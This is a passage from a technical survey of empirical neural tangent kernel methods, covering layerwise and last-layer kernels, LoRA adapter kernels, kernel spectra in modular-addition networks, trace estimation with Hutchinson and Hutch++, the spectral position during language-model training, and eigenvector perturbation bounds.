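The main tests used ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 500 distilled images. Mahowald and colleagues report that distillation reduces the number of gradient computations by a factor of 20 to 100. Together, the three stages reduce computation and storage by a factor of up to about 100,000. These figures cover constructing the kernel but not the separate optimisation that creates the distilled images. In the kernels for individual classes, 31 to 41 modes accounted for 95% of the trace, which supports the claim that even the distilled images are redundant.

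Fidelity here is the share of test images for which kernel regression predicts the same class as the network. Replacing the gradients of the 500 distilled images with five synthetic gradients in total gave 78% fidelity and 76% accuracy. Five real gradients selected from the distilled images by leverage scores, k-means or farthest-point search, or at random, did much worse.

A kernel can have high fidelity even when most of the spectrum is missing. A kernel built from five gradients has at most five nonzero eigenvalues, but Mahowald and colleagues needed at least 31 to cover 95% of the trace. High fidelity therefore shows that a few directions are enough to reproduce most of the network's decisions. Mahowald and colleagues did not compare the reduced kernel's eigenvectors with those of the full kernel on real images.

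The third stage also doesn't help much with finding eigenmodes, because it needs the eigenvectors of the distilled kernel to build its gradients. The first stage could be more useful, since its images can serve as landmarks. Mahowald and colleagues show that projecting the real gradients onto the synthetic ones gives exactly the Nyström formula. They split the error into a part that any approximation of the same rank must leave and a part that comes from choosing the wrong directions.

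The eigenvalues of the distilled kernel are harder to interpret. Synthetic images are not random draws from the data, so dividing an eigenvalue by the number of synthetic images doesn't estimate λ/N for the real dataset. A pattern's eigenvalue depends on how many real inputs share it, and distillation may change those proportions. Recovering the real dataset's eigenmodes requires the block C, which compares every real input with the synthetic ones. Computing C means running the whole dataset through the network again, which gives up much of the saving in gradient computations.

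## Computing the kernel one layer at a time

Restricting the kernel to one layer's parameters introduces no numerical error, but the resulting kernel describes how the outputs would move if only that layer trained, rather than all of them.

Group the columns of the Jacobian by layer, so that J = [J₁ … J_L]. Then

K = JJᵀ = Σ_l J_l J_lᵀ = Σ_l K_l,

where K_l is the layerwise kernel of layer l. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this sum to study which layers of a language model to fine-tune. The infinite-width kernel is also a sum over layers, and *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) writes out each term. If a network uses the same matrix in two places, both uses belong to a single K_l, because splitting them would lose the cross terms.

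When the eigenvalues are ranked by size, adding a layer never lowers the eigenvalue at any rank, and raises it by at most the largest eigenvalue of the added kernel. This is a standard result for matrices without negative eigenvalues. There is no equally simple rule for the eigenvectors.

### Cost and scale

A kernel-vector product takes less work for one layer than for the whole network. The VJP can stop when it reaches the layer, the JVP carries derivatives only from there to the output, and the vector passed between them has one entry per parameter of that layer. The saving is largest near the output, but it disappears if every layer's kernel is needed, since Lanczos then has to run once per layer. For an N by N Gram matrix, however, a program that works through the layers already computes each K_l before adding it to the total. Storing each K_l separately takes only 4 megabytes per layer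 for 1,024 inputs.

Separate kernels also prevent one layer from hiding the others. A layer whose gradients are ten times as long as another's contributes a hundred times as much to the sum. Under plain gradient descent with one learning rate, this imbalance is informative because the layer with the largest contribution also moves the outputs the most. If each layer has its own learning rate η_l, the relevant kernel is Σ η_l K_l, as *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) defines it. Adam rescales every parameter's gradient, so the sizes in the unweighted sum don't reliably reflect its updates.

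The sizes even depend on how the code stores the weights. Replacing a matrix W with 2V and training V multiplies that layer's kernel by four, although the network computes the same function. A layer's share of the kernel is therefore meaningful only for a given parameterisation and optimiser.

### The last layer

For a linear last layer f = Wh + b, the identity for dense layers reduces the kernel to the Gram matrix of the last hidden layer's features h, with 1 added to each entry for the bias. This matrix is repeated once per output. Computing it takes one forward pass per input and no gradients.

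This "conjugate kernel" has at most n + 1 independent eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, where n is the number of features. If one subtracts the mean from each feature, the kernel's eigenvectors are the scores from principal component analysis. The kernel describes the features the network already has, but not how training could change them.

Qadeer, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression*, argue that the last-layer kernel can often replace the full kernel. They trained 100 small networks with the smooth tanh nonlinearity on each of three one-dimensional functions, then fitted the same data by kernel regression. Both kernels had similar test errors, well below the networks'. With ReLU, the full kernel had a higher test error than either the last-layer kernel or the networks. Qadeer and colleagues attribute this to the jump in ReLU's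 derivative, which lets the full kernel fit discontinuous functions that match the training points but not the points between them. The last-layer kernel was more accurate because it lacked some of the full kernel's modes.

They also obtained test errors several orders of magnitude lower by fitting the last-layer features directly instead of their Gram matrix. Forming the Gram matrix squares the singular values, so rounding error distorts the small ones more. For the same reason, a singular value decomposition of the feature matrix is the safer way to compute the smaller eigenmodes of this kernel.

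Training only the last layer also worked for larger models. When GPT-2, Falcon 7B and Llama-2 7B were used to classify the sentiment of 359 tweets, it reached at least 96% of the test accuracy of training all the weights. For Llama-2, the accuracy was 87.4% with only the last layer trained and 90.5% with all the weights trained. This shows that the pretrained features were good enough for the task, but not that the two kernels are alike.

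The tests by Engel and colleagues give more reason for caution. In the comparison described earlier, their last-layer kernel matched the trained networks less closely than the normalised trace kernel did. It also failed to detect the CIFAR-10 images with the yellow square, which all the other kernels detected almost perfectly. Engel and colleagues report a precision of 1.65% and a recall of 50.61% for it. These figures may be swapped, because with equal numbers of clean and altered images, a recall of 50% implies a precision of at least 33%. If so, the kernel flagged very few images and was right about half the time, which is no better than chance.

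Engel and colleagues suggest that the last layer is more sensitive to neural collapse, in which a classifier's features for all images of a class become nearly identical. A kernel computed from that layer then loses details that earlier layers still distinguish. The "embedding kernel", which adds the Gram matrices of features from several layers, raised Kendall's τ from 0.630 to 0.768 for ResNet18 and from 0.52 to 0.65 for BERT-base, and detected the altered images with a precision of 99.71%. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) raises the same concern about ignoring earlier layers, and cites work in which last-layer explanations gave worse results for language models.

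The last-layer features can still be useful if they span the right patterns but weight them wrongly. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) approximates the gradients for the earlier layers by a linear function of these features. Let Φ hold the last-layer features of all inputs in its rows, and suppose the earlier layers' gradients are ΦA for some matrix A. Then

K ≈ Φ(I + AAᵀ)Φᵀ.

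Every mode of this kernel is a combination of the columns of Φ, but the factor I + AAᵀ can change the order of the modes and their eigenvectors. The approximation fails for any pattern that the earlier layers can learn but the last-layer features don't contain.

### Kernels of LoRA adapters

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds a trainable product BA, where A has only k rows. Usually A starts out random and B starts at zero. The gradient with respect to A is then zero, because any change to A is multiplied by B. The gradient with respect to B is the multiplication table of the output derivatives δ and the shortened input Ah. With H and Δ holding the inputs and derivatives as before, the layer's kernel changes from

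(HHᵀ) ∘ (ΔΔᵀ) to (HAᵀAHᵀ) ∘ (ΔΔᵀ).

Initially, the adapter kernel is therefore computed from a random projection of the layer's inputs and the unchanged derivatives. Once B is no longer zero, A contributes a second term.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* proves that the entries of the two kernels are close if k is large enough. For N inputs, the probability that any entry is off by more than ε, relative to the maximum size the theorem allows, is at most

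4N² exp(−(ε² − ε³)k/4).

With 1,024 inputs and ε = 0.1, this bound is below 1 only when k exceeds about 6,800, over ten times the residual width of Gemma-3-270M. Adapters typically have rank k = 8 or 16. At k = 8, the squared length of a single projected input has a relative standard deviation of 50%. If 100 equally important matrices had independent adapters, the error in their sum would fall to about 5%.

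The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. They compared predictions from the LoRA kernel and the full kernel on six language tasks, using RoBERTa-base and 16 or 64 examples per class. In 8 of the 12 comparisons, the LoRA kernel scored within one point of the full kernel. The largest difference was 3.8 points, on a task where scores varied by about 5 points between random samples. The experiments did not compare the kernels' eigenvectors.

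The review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) cites a related proof that, with N examples, full fine-tuning in the fixed-kernel regime has a solution of rank at most about √N, or 32 for 1,024 examples. But a rank high enough to fit the data may be too low to reproduce the kernel's modes.

### Modular addition in a one-layer MLP

Lin's two experiments on addition modulo 29 show what the layers contribute in networks whose algorithm is known. The MLP computes W₂(W₁x)², where x marks the two numbers a and b with a 1 each and has zeros elsewhere. Let h = W₁x, and let w hold the weights from the 512 hidden units to one output. The layerwise kernels for that output are

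K₁ = 4(x·x′) Σ_k w_k² h_k h′_k and K₂ = Σ_k h_k² h′_k².

Their sum has the two blocks of 56 eigenmodes described earlier. There are 14 distinct frequencies modulo 29, each with a sine and a cosine, so the waves in a alone span 28 dimensions, as do those in b, a + b and a − b. The first block scored 27.54 out of 28 for the waves in a, and the second scored 26.53 for those in a + b.

Lin traces the first block to the factor x·x′, which counts how many numbers two inputs share. At initialisation, averaged over random weights, K₁ is proportional to (x·x′)² and K₂ to the same matrix plus a constant. Over all 841 pairs (a, b), the matrix with entries (x·x′)² has one constant eigenvector with eigenvalue 60, 56 eigenvectors with eigenvalue 31, and 784 with eigenvalue 2. The 56 are the mean-zero patterns that depend on a alone or b alone. The architecture and data therefore produce the first block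 before any training.

This test cannot show that the network represents its patterns as waves. The 28 waves in a span every mean-zero function of a, so the first block would match any other complete set of such functions equally well. The second block's score shows only that its patterns depend on a + b or a − b.

The second block appeared with grokking, the delayed and sudden onset of generalisation. Accuracy on unseen sums rose from 0 to 100% between about epochs 75 and 100, after the network had already learned its training examples perfectly. The block's match with the waves in a + b rose smoothly until around the end of that transition. Lin does not establish which properties of the trained weights create this block.

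### Modular addition in a one-layer Transformer

The Transformer is a sharper test because it uses only a few frequencies, which vary between training runs. In the run Lin describes, it used 2 of the 14 frequencies. The model has no layer normalisation, and the eigenvalues of its layerwise kernels differ by orders of magnitude. The largest layers dominate the full spectrum, so Lin examined each layer separately.

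The table shows how closely groups of eigenvectors match the waves at the two key frequencies. In the column for a and b, each wave in a is added to the same wave in b. A perfect score is 4, and random vectors scored between 0.10 and 0.16.

| Parameters | Eigenvectors | Waves in a and b | Waves in a + b | Waves in a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention value and output matrices | top 5 | 3.86 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
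| MLP input matrix | top 5 | 3.89 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| MLP output matrix | top 5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| MLP output matrix | next 4 | 0.02 | 3.94 | 0.01 |
| Unembedding | top 5 | 0.02 | 3.97 | 0.02 |
| Unembedding | next 4 | 3.92 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Two frequencies give four waves, and Lin attributes the fifth eigenvector in each top group to a constant pattern. The order of the modes follows the computation, with waves in the separate inputs ranking first in the attention and MLP matrices and waves in the sum ranking first at the unembedding, where the model produces its answer. At the unembedding, as in the MLP, the match with the sum waves rose fastest around the onset of grokking, at about epoch 200.

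However, four of the six rows don't require gradients. The unembedding kernel is the Gram matrix of the final residual vectors. For a single output, the kernel of the MLP output matrix is the Gram matrix of the MLP's hidden activations times a constant, because only linear operations follow that matrix. Principal component analysis without centring would give the same eigenvectors. In a deeper model, later blocks respond differently to different inputs, so the kernel of an earlier MLP matrix also depends on the derivatives. This applies to most of the matrices in Lin's Gemma experiment.

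### Eigenvectors of a sum

The eigenvectors of K are generally not those of any K_l. Suppose two layers have the kernels

K₁ = [[3, 0], [0, 0]] and K₂ = [[1, 1], [1, 1]].

The leading eigenvector of K₁ lies along the first axis, and that of K₂ is at 45 degrees to it. Their sum, [[4, 1], [1, 1]], has the leading eigenvector q = (0.957, 0.290), with eigenvalue 4.30. This vector is about 17 degrees from the first axis and is not an eigenvector of K₁ or K₂.

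The eigenvalue still splits exactly between the layers. For any eigenvector q of K with length 1,

λ = qᵀKq = Σ_l qᵀK_l q = Σ_l ‖J_lᵀq‖².

In the example, K₁ contributes 2.75 and K₂ contributes 1.55. The last form of the formula lets us compute these contributions with one VJP. The VJP with q gives the gradient for all parameters, and each layer's contribution is the squared length of its part of that gradient. A user can therefore find the modes of the full kernel with Lanczos and attribute each one to layers with one extra backward pass over the data.

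Looking only at the leading modes of separate layers can miss the network's most important mode. Suppose each of 18 layers has its own mode with eigenvalue 3, all of them share another mode with eigenvalue 1, and all these modes are perpendicular. The shared mode comes second in every layer, but its eigenvalues add up to 18 in the full kernel, six times the eigenvalue of any other mode. Lin computed Gemma's modes separately for 18 matrices and suggests studying several matrices or layers together as a next step.

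## Measuring summaries of the spectrum instead of its eigenmodes

Many questions about training don't require eigenvectors. One number per checkpoint may be enough to check whether a network is still changing its features. Hazelden (2025) takes this view in *Fast Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment, Norm and Effective Rank via Trace Estimation* and focuses on the three quantities in the title. Alignment compares two kernels and can show how far training has moved from the lazy regime. Effective rank measures how many modes contribute substantially to the spectrum. All three quantities are combinations of traces, which can be estimated from a few random vectors.

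### Hutchinson's estimator

The trace of K is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Hutchinson's estimator draws a vector v of independent random signs and computes

vᵀKv = Σᵢ Kᵢᵢvᵢ² + Σ_(i≠j) Kᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ.

Every vᵢ² is 1, so the first sum is exactly the trace. The products vᵢvⱼ are equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the second sum averages to zero. The random output signs in the section on merging outputs work the same way.

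For the eNTK, vᵀKv equals ‖Jᵀv‖², so each estimate takes one VJP and no forward-mode differentiation. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, 2026) gives the variance of an average over m vectors as 2/m times the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of K, which is at most (2/m)Σλᵢ². The error relative to the trace can therefore be largest when a single mode dominates. For example, if a kernel has one eigenvalue of 100 and a thousand of 0.1, its trace is 200, and the typical error with 20 random vectors can reach 16% of the trace. The spread of the 20 individual estimates gives an error bar without further computation.

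The trace doesn't depend on entries that link different inputs, so a program can leave them out and avoid their noise. It draws a separate vector of random signs vᵢ for each input and adds up the squared gradient lengths ‖Jᵢᵀvᵢ‖², where Jᵢ holds the rows of J for input i. If the network has one scalar output per input, this sum is the exact trace. The gradient-norm formulas in the section on exact kernels give all these lengths from one backward pass. Epperly and colleagues describe the general idea, which they call stochastic probing, for matrices whose entries fall into groups.

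### Hutch++

Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020), in *Hutch++*, reduce the error by handling the leading modes separately. Given a budget of m matrix-vector products, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Multiply K by m/3 random sign vectors, and compute a matrix Q whose perpendicular unit columns span the results.
2. Multiply K by Q, and compute tr(QᵀKQ) exactly.
3. Draw another m/3 random vectors, subtract their components along the columns of Q, and use them in Hutchinson's estimator for the rest of the trace.

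Multiplying by K amplifies the leading modes, so Q roughly captures them, and only the remainder adds random error. In the example, removing the first mode exactly would lower the error with 20 vectors from 16% to 0.5%.

The improvement holds for any kernel. If Q contained the k leading modes exactly, the largest remaining eigenvalue would be at most tr(K)/k, since the k eigenvalues before it are at least as large. The squares of the remaining eigenvalues would then sum to at most tr(K)²/k, so Hutchinson's estimator, applied to the remainder with m vectors, would have an error of order tr(K)/√(km). If k and m both grow in proportion to the budget, the error is inversely proportional to the number of products, instead of to its square root. An error of 1% therefore takes on the order of 100 products, while Hutchinson's estimator alone can need on the order of 10,000.

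Meyer and colleagues prove that the approximate Q from a single multiplication is good enough for this rate, and that no algorithm restricted to matrix-vector products can improve on the rate by more than a logarithmic factor. *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (2021) adds a version that chooses the number of products to reach a given error tolerance.

Diagonalising QᵀKQ also gives rough eigenvectors, the same ones as one round of the randomised subspace iteration described in the section on Lanczos.

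### Norm, effective rank and alignment

The squared Frobenius norm of the kernel is

‖K‖_F² = tr(K²) = Σλᵢ².

The effective rank compares this with the squared trace:

r = (tr K)²/tr(K²) = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ².

If k eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero, the effective rank is k. A kernel with one eigenvalue of 100 and 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.1 has an effective rank of 4.0, although it has 1,001 nonzero modes.

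The alignment of two kernels is the cosine that Fort and colleagues used to follow the kernel through training:

cos(K₁, K₂) = tr(K₁K₂)/(‖K₁‖_F‖K₂‖_F).

Hutchinson's estimator also estimates these traces, because vᵀK²v = ‖Kv‖² and vᵀK₁K₂v = (K₁v)·(K₂v). Each random vector requires one product with each kernel. A program that saves Kv for the same few vectors at every checkpoint can later compare any two checkpoints without reloading either model. Alignment can therefore be estimated from kernel-vector products alone, although Nikolaou and colleagues write that measuring it requires explicit kernel entries.

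The effective rank can be almost insensitive to every mode after the first. Shukla (2025), in *The Spectral Dimension of NTKs is Constant*, estimated it for the trace kernels of randomly initialized ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 networks on 1,000 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The values lay between 1.0 and 1.3 and barely depended on the number of images. Shukla proves that they should level off, because for N random inputs tr(K) and ‖K‖_F both grow in proportion to N, so the effective rank approaches E[k(x, x)]²/E[k(x, x′)²], where x and x′ are independent inputs. The estimates are probably a few percent too low, because Shukla squares noisy kernel entries, which adds their variance to tr(K²).

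If the first mode holds 94% of the trace, the effective rank is 1.13 whether the other 6% belongs to one mode or a thousand. Someone interested in the later modes should therefore first compute the leading eigenvalue and subtract its contribution from both sums. The effective rank also depends on the choice of kernel. At initialisation, the full eNTK of a very wide network with ten outputs has ten nearly equal copies of each eigenvalue, so its effective rank is about ten times that of the merged kernel.

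### Hazelden's tests on small networks

Hazelden tested trace estimation on two networks, each given 50 random inputs. The first was a fully connected network (MLP) with 15 layers of 64 units. The second was a GRU, a recurrent network that updates a hidden state at every time step, and its kernel covered all 64 hidden units at 15 time steps. Hazelden tested the other quantities on a trained MNIST classifier.

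| Network and quantity | Rows in the kernel | Parameters | Exact calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, trace | 3,200 | 64,704 | 1.96 seconds | error below 0.0001% in 0.06 seconds |
| GRU, trace | 48,000 | 14,592 | 26 minutes | 1% error in under 0.1 seconds; 0.01% in about 10 seconds |
| MNIST classifier: norm, alignment, effective rank | 5,120 | about 204,000 | not reported in seconds | 1% error in about 1% of the exact time |

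Hutch++ was the fastest method for high accuracy. For rough estimates, Hazelden's "one-sided" estimators could be faster. RHutch averages ‖Jᵀv‖² and uses only VJPs, while FHutch averages ‖Jp‖² over random directions p in parameter space and uses only JVPs. With fewer than 100 vectors, RHutch was the fastest on the MLP. On the GRU, FHutch was the fastest for errors above roughly 0.2%.

Hazelden attributes this to the size of the space each method samples. The MLP has fewer outputs than parameters, while the GRU has more hidden states than parameters. But the two estimators have the same variance with independent Gaussian vectors, because JJᵀ and JᵀJ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Hazelden makes many of the vectors perpendicular, which helps more in a smaller space, but 50 vectors cover less than 2% of the MLP's 3,200 dimensions. The relative speed of forward- and reverse-mode differentiation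 may therefore matter more than the size of the space.

The speedups for the trace also depend on a slow baseline. Hazelden's exact calculation uses one kernel-vector product per row, or 3,200 for the MLP. Since the trace doesn't involve kernel entries that pair different inputs, 64 backward passes with the gradient-norm formulas, one per output, would compute it exactly. The estimate for the MLP used about 600 products, about a fifth as many as the exact calculation, but ran 33 times faster. Most of that speedup must come from how the computer handled the large batch of products in the exact calculation.

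The MNIST test is better evidence for Hutch++, because the norm, alignment and effective rank depend on kernel entries between different inputs. The classifier had one hidden layer of 256 units and about 97% test accuracy, and the kernel covered its ten outputs on 512 test digits. Reaching 1% error took 60 matrix-vector products, compared with 5,120 for the exact calculation. Reaching 0.01% error took 7.5% of the exact calculation's time for the norm and alignment, and about 25% for the effective rank.

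Hazelden ran everything on a desktop CPU, using networks far smaller than a language model. The method could scale well, because the number of products should depend on how quickly the eigenvalues fall and not directly on the size of the kernel. But 60 products is slightly more than the 50 that Lin used to approximate 25 eigenvectors for one Gemma matrix, so at an accuracy of 1% these summaries would save little computation over Lanczos, although they have the advantage of including the whole spectrum.

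### The density of eigenvalues

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the eigenvalue distribution, which is more informative than a trace or an effective rank. It can approximate any sum of the form Σf(λᵢ) = tr f(K). If f is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, the sum is the number of eigenvalues above the threshold. If f(λ) = λ/(λ + ρ), the sum is the effective dimension d(ρ), which determines how far one can compress gradients for a regularised inverse.

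The method combines Hutchinson's estimator with Lanczos iteration. It starts Lanczos from a random vector v and runs m steps, which produce the small matrix T. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) describes how to read a distribution off T. Each eigenvalue θⱼ of T is a position on the axis, and its weight wⱼ is the square of the first entry of the corresponding unit eigenvector of T. Then

vᵀf(K)v ≈ ‖v‖² Σⱼ wⱼf(θⱼ).

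The approximation is exact if f is a polynomial of degree below 2m, as *Why Transformers Need Adam* (2024) explains. Averaging this approximation over several random starting vectors estimates tr f(K).

The example kernel in the section on Lanczos had eigenvalues 100, 10 and 1, and the starting vector had equal parts of all three eigenvectors. After two steps, T has eigenvalues 99.58 and 5.07, with weights 0.34 and 0.66. The estimated distribution therefore has about a third of the eigenvalues near 100 and two thirds near 5. Its mean is exactly right, but two steps can't separate the eigenvalues 10 and 1.

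*PyHessian* (2019) draws a smooth curve by replacing each position with a narrow Gaussian bump. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) does the same and averages over a few random vectors. These papers study the Hessian of the loss, but the algorithm needs only matrix-vector products, so replacing the Hessian-vector product with Kv gives the density for the eNTK. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) warns that lost orthogonality creates duplicate "ghost" eigenvalues here too. To prevent this, *Flatness is a False Friend* reorthogonalises the Lanczos vectors at every step.

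A density describes the bulk of the spectrum better than it describes the leading modes. In Gemma's reduced kernel with 655,360 rows, each leading mode accounts for 1/655,360 of the density's total weight, which is too little to see in an ordinary plot. Lanczos finds the leading eigenvalues accurately, and the density covers the small ones that Lanczos cannot resolve individually. If only the sum of the small eigenvalues matters, as for the noise floor of random projection, one can estimate the trace and subtract the leading eigenvalues.

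### Deriving the spectral position

None of these summaries depends on the loss, so they can't tell us where in the spectrum the network is currently learning. Nikolaou and colleagues designed a number for this purpose, the spectral position. They start from the first-order decrease in the loss per unit of learning rate, gᵀKg. Since gᵀKg = ‖Jᵀg‖², this is the squared length of the ordinary loss gradient with respect to the parameters. Dividing it by the squared length of g and by the kernel's trace gives

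χ = ‖Jᵀg‖²/(‖g‖² tr K) = Σᵢ [(uᵢᵀg)²/‖g‖²] · [λᵢ/tr K].

The first bracket is the share of the output gradient g that lies along mode i, and these shares add up to 1. The second bracket is the mode's share of the trace. The spectral position χ is therefore an average of the normalised eigenvalues, weighted by each mode's share of g. It is close to 1 if one mode has most of the trace and most of g, and close to 0 if g lies mostly along modes with small eigenvalues. The calculation needs no eigenvectors and is exact apart from random error in the trace.

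Nikolaou and colleagues show that the spectral position equals the alignment between K and ggᵀ, multiplied by ‖K‖_F/tr K. This factor is 1/√r, where r is the effective rank. The spectral position can therefore fall either because the gradient has shifted toward modes with smaller eigenvalues or because the kernel's eigenvalues have become more even.

For a large vocabulary, computing the exact trace would take one backward pass per output. Nikolaou and colleagues instead use Hutchinson's estimator with 10 random sign vectors. On a model with 7.2 million parameters, the estimate at a single training step had a relative standard deviation of 23%. They average over 50 consecutive steps, drawing new signs at each step, which lowers the relative standard deviation to about 3.3%.

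Minibatches change the formula. A training step uses the gradient from one batch, A, but its effect on the loss has to be measured on another batch, B. The numerator becomes the inner product of the two batches' loss gradients, and the denominator becomes

‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖ ‖J_A‖_F ‖J_B‖_F.

The result is no longer an average of eigenvalues with positive weights. It can be negative if a step that reduces the loss on A raises the loss on B. Overfitting can also lower the result without a shift towards weaker modes. Nikolaou and colleagues observed this when they trained only the last layer of a network, and they kept only the highest 10% of the values in each measurement window to reduce the effect.

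### Spectral position during language-model training

The main experiments used Llama 2-style models. Eight, with 1.2 to 134 million parameters, learned to predict the next token in SimpleStories, a collection of 2 million short stories with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Seven others, with 103,000 to 12.5 million parameters, learned to predict the next pixel in greyscale images from CIFAR-5M, a large set of generated images similar to those in CIFAR-10. Batch A was the current training batch, and batch B came from a fixed validation set.

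In both settings, the spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training, and larger models reached lower values. It levelled off in the smaller models but kept falling in the larger ones. Vision transformers trained to classify CIFAR-5M images showed the same pattern. The models also ranked in the same order by size under a parameterisation designed to keep the strength of feature learning constant as width changes.

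Over the same period, the trace grew roughly tenfold. Because the trace is in the denominator of the spectral position, its growth explains part of the fall, but the spectral position fell by a much larger factor. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that larger models do better because they can learn from weaker modes. Their evidence is correlational, and they say that establishing the mechanism would take controlled interventions. At a fixed amount of compute, the spectral position rises and falls with the test loss, so it may only reflect how well a model has fitted the data.

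The measurements show which modes plain gradient descent would use at each checkpoint, but all these models were trained with AdamW, whose updates may use different modes.

Measuring the spectral position added about 27% to the computation on SimpleStories and 39% on CIFAR-5M, well below the factor of 2 that Nikolaou and colleagues give as an upper limit. The overhead on SimpleStories was low because they measured only 801 of the 66,116 training steps. Each measured step takes 22 additional forward and backward passes, 11 on each of two batches, of which 10 estimate the trace and one computes the loss gradient. Measuring at every step would multiply the training computation by about 23, but measuring at a few dozen checkpoints adds little. The method must also store a second gradient as large as the model.

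### Different modes with the same average

Suppose a kernel has two modes, with eigenvalues 9 and 1, and the loss gradient lies entirely along the leading mode. The spectral position is then 0.9. It falls to 0.5 if half of the gradient's squared length moves to the second mode, but also if the gradient stays where it is and both eigenvalues become 5. So we can't tell from this average alone whether the network has begun learning a new pattern or its kernel has changed.

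With more modes, the ambiguity remains even if the kernel is fixed. For eigenvalues 6, 3 and 1, a gradient entirely along the middle mode gives 3/10 = 0.3. A gradient with 40% of its squared length along the first mode and 60% along the last also gives 0.4 · 0.6 + 0.6 · 0.1 = 0.3. For the second gradient, the first mode produces 80% of the decrease in the loss and the middle mode produces none.

If Lanczos starts from g instead of a random vector, the weights from T approximate how the loss gradient is distributed over the eigenvalues, which the average alone does not show. The first coefficient, α₁, is gᵀKg/‖g‖², so dividing it by the trace gives the spectral position. Each further step takes one more kernel-vector product and adds detail to the distribution. In the example with eigenvalues 6, 3 and 1, two steps are enough to tell the two gradients apart. g and K must come from the same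 batch. Nikolaou and colleagues do not report trying this calculation.

Knowing which eigenvalues matter doesn't identify the corresponding patterns over the data. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest measuring the spectral position on inputs whose loss gradient lies along a single mode, which would show when the network starts and stops learning that mode. They call constructing such inputs without a full eigendecomposition "the open problem". For a leading mode, it is simpler to find the eigenvector u with Lanczos and compute the mode's share of the first-order loss decrease, λ(uᵀg)²/‖Jᵀg‖². This doesn't work in the tail, where finding single modes with Lanczos is impractical.

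## How much the approximations change the leading eigenvectors

Two kernels can be close in norm and still have quite different leading eigenvectors. Most tests of the approximations compare norms, individual eigenvalues or predictions, so someone who sorts inputs by an approximate eigenvector can't use them to check whether the exact kernel has the same pattern. Whether it does depends on both the size of the approximation error and the gaps between the kernel's eigenvalues.

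### A 5% error that turns an eigenvector by 22.5 degrees

Suppose the exact kernel K is diagonal with entries 10, 9 and 1, so its eigenvectors are the three axes. An approximation adds 0.5 in the two positions that link the first two modes:

K̂ = [[10, 0.5, 0], [0.5, 9, 0], [0, 0, 1]].

The error E = K̂ − K has a Frobenius norm of 0.71, about 5% of K's norm of 13.5. The cosine between the two kernels is 0.999, and the two largest eigenvalues move only slightly, to 10.21 and 8.79. But the leading eigenvector becomes (0.924, 0.383, 0), which is 22.5 degrees from the first axis. The second eigenvector turns by the same angle in the same plane, so the two-dimensional leading eigenspace doesn't change.

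A standard first-order formula explains this:

û₁ ≈ u₁ + Σ_(j>1) [u_jᵀEu₁/(λ₁ − λ_j)] u_j.

The error E mixes another mode u_j into the first in proportion to the strength of the coupling between them, and in inverse proportion to the difference between their eigenvalues. Here the first two eigenvalues differ by only 1. If E instead coupled the second and third modes, whose eigenvalues differ by 8, with the same strength of 0.5, it would turn the plane spanned by the first two modes by only 3.6 degrees.

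### Weyl's inequality and the Davis–Kahan bound

Weyl's inequality limits the error in every eigenvalue:

|λ̂ᵢ − λᵢ| ≤ ‖E‖,

where ‖E‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of E. It holds whatever the gaps are. In the example, ‖E‖ is 0.5 and the two largest eigenvalues each move by 0.21. Since the Frobenius norm is never smaller than ‖E‖, a small Frobenius error also guarantees accurate eigenvalues, at least for those much larger than the error.

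The corresponding result for eigenvectors is the Davis–Kahan theorem. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) describes its bound as proportional to the error and inversely proportional to the spectral gap. The classical form uses eigenvalues from both matrices. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version that needs only the gaps of the exact matrix. For a single eigenvector, it is

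sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/gap,

where θ is the angle between the exact and approximate eigenvectors and the gap is the distance to the nearest other eigenvalue. For a group of d neighbouring modes, the gap is the distance from the group to the nearest eigenvalue outside it, and ‖E‖ is multiplied by √d. Gaps inside the group don't matter.

In the example, the bound for the first eigenvector is 2 · 0.5/1 = 1, which allows any angle. The bound for the leading plane is 0.18, or about 10 degrees. The plane does not move, but the bound must hold for any error of that size.

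The factor of 2 cannot be improved. Yu and colleagues give an example with exact eigenvalues 3 and 1, where the approximation changes the 3 to slightly less than 2 and the 1 to exactly 2. Each eigenvalue moves by about half the gap, which swaps their order and turns the leading eigenvector by 90 degrees.

The guarantee can be much stronger for the first eigenvector than for the others, as with the MNIST eigenvalues that Jacot and colleagues measured (0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078). An error of 5% of the largest eigenvalue leaves the first eigenvector within 6 degrees of its true direction. But that error, 0.0023, is larger than the second and third eigenvalues combined, so there is no guarantee for their eigenvectors. The guarantee limits the angle of the second eigenvector only if the error is below 0.00015, or 0.3% of the largest eigenvalue.

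In practice, errors often change the eigenvectors less than this worst case. *Matrix Perturbation* (2023) points out that the gap is smaller than the error in many applications, and cites stronger bounds for low-rank matrices with random errors. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) develops bounds for gaps too small for the classical theorem to be useful. A random error is unlikely to link two particular modes as strongly as its overall size would allow. This reasoning applies to errors from random projection, but not to systematic changes such as merging the outputs.

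### Comparing eigenspaces by principal angles

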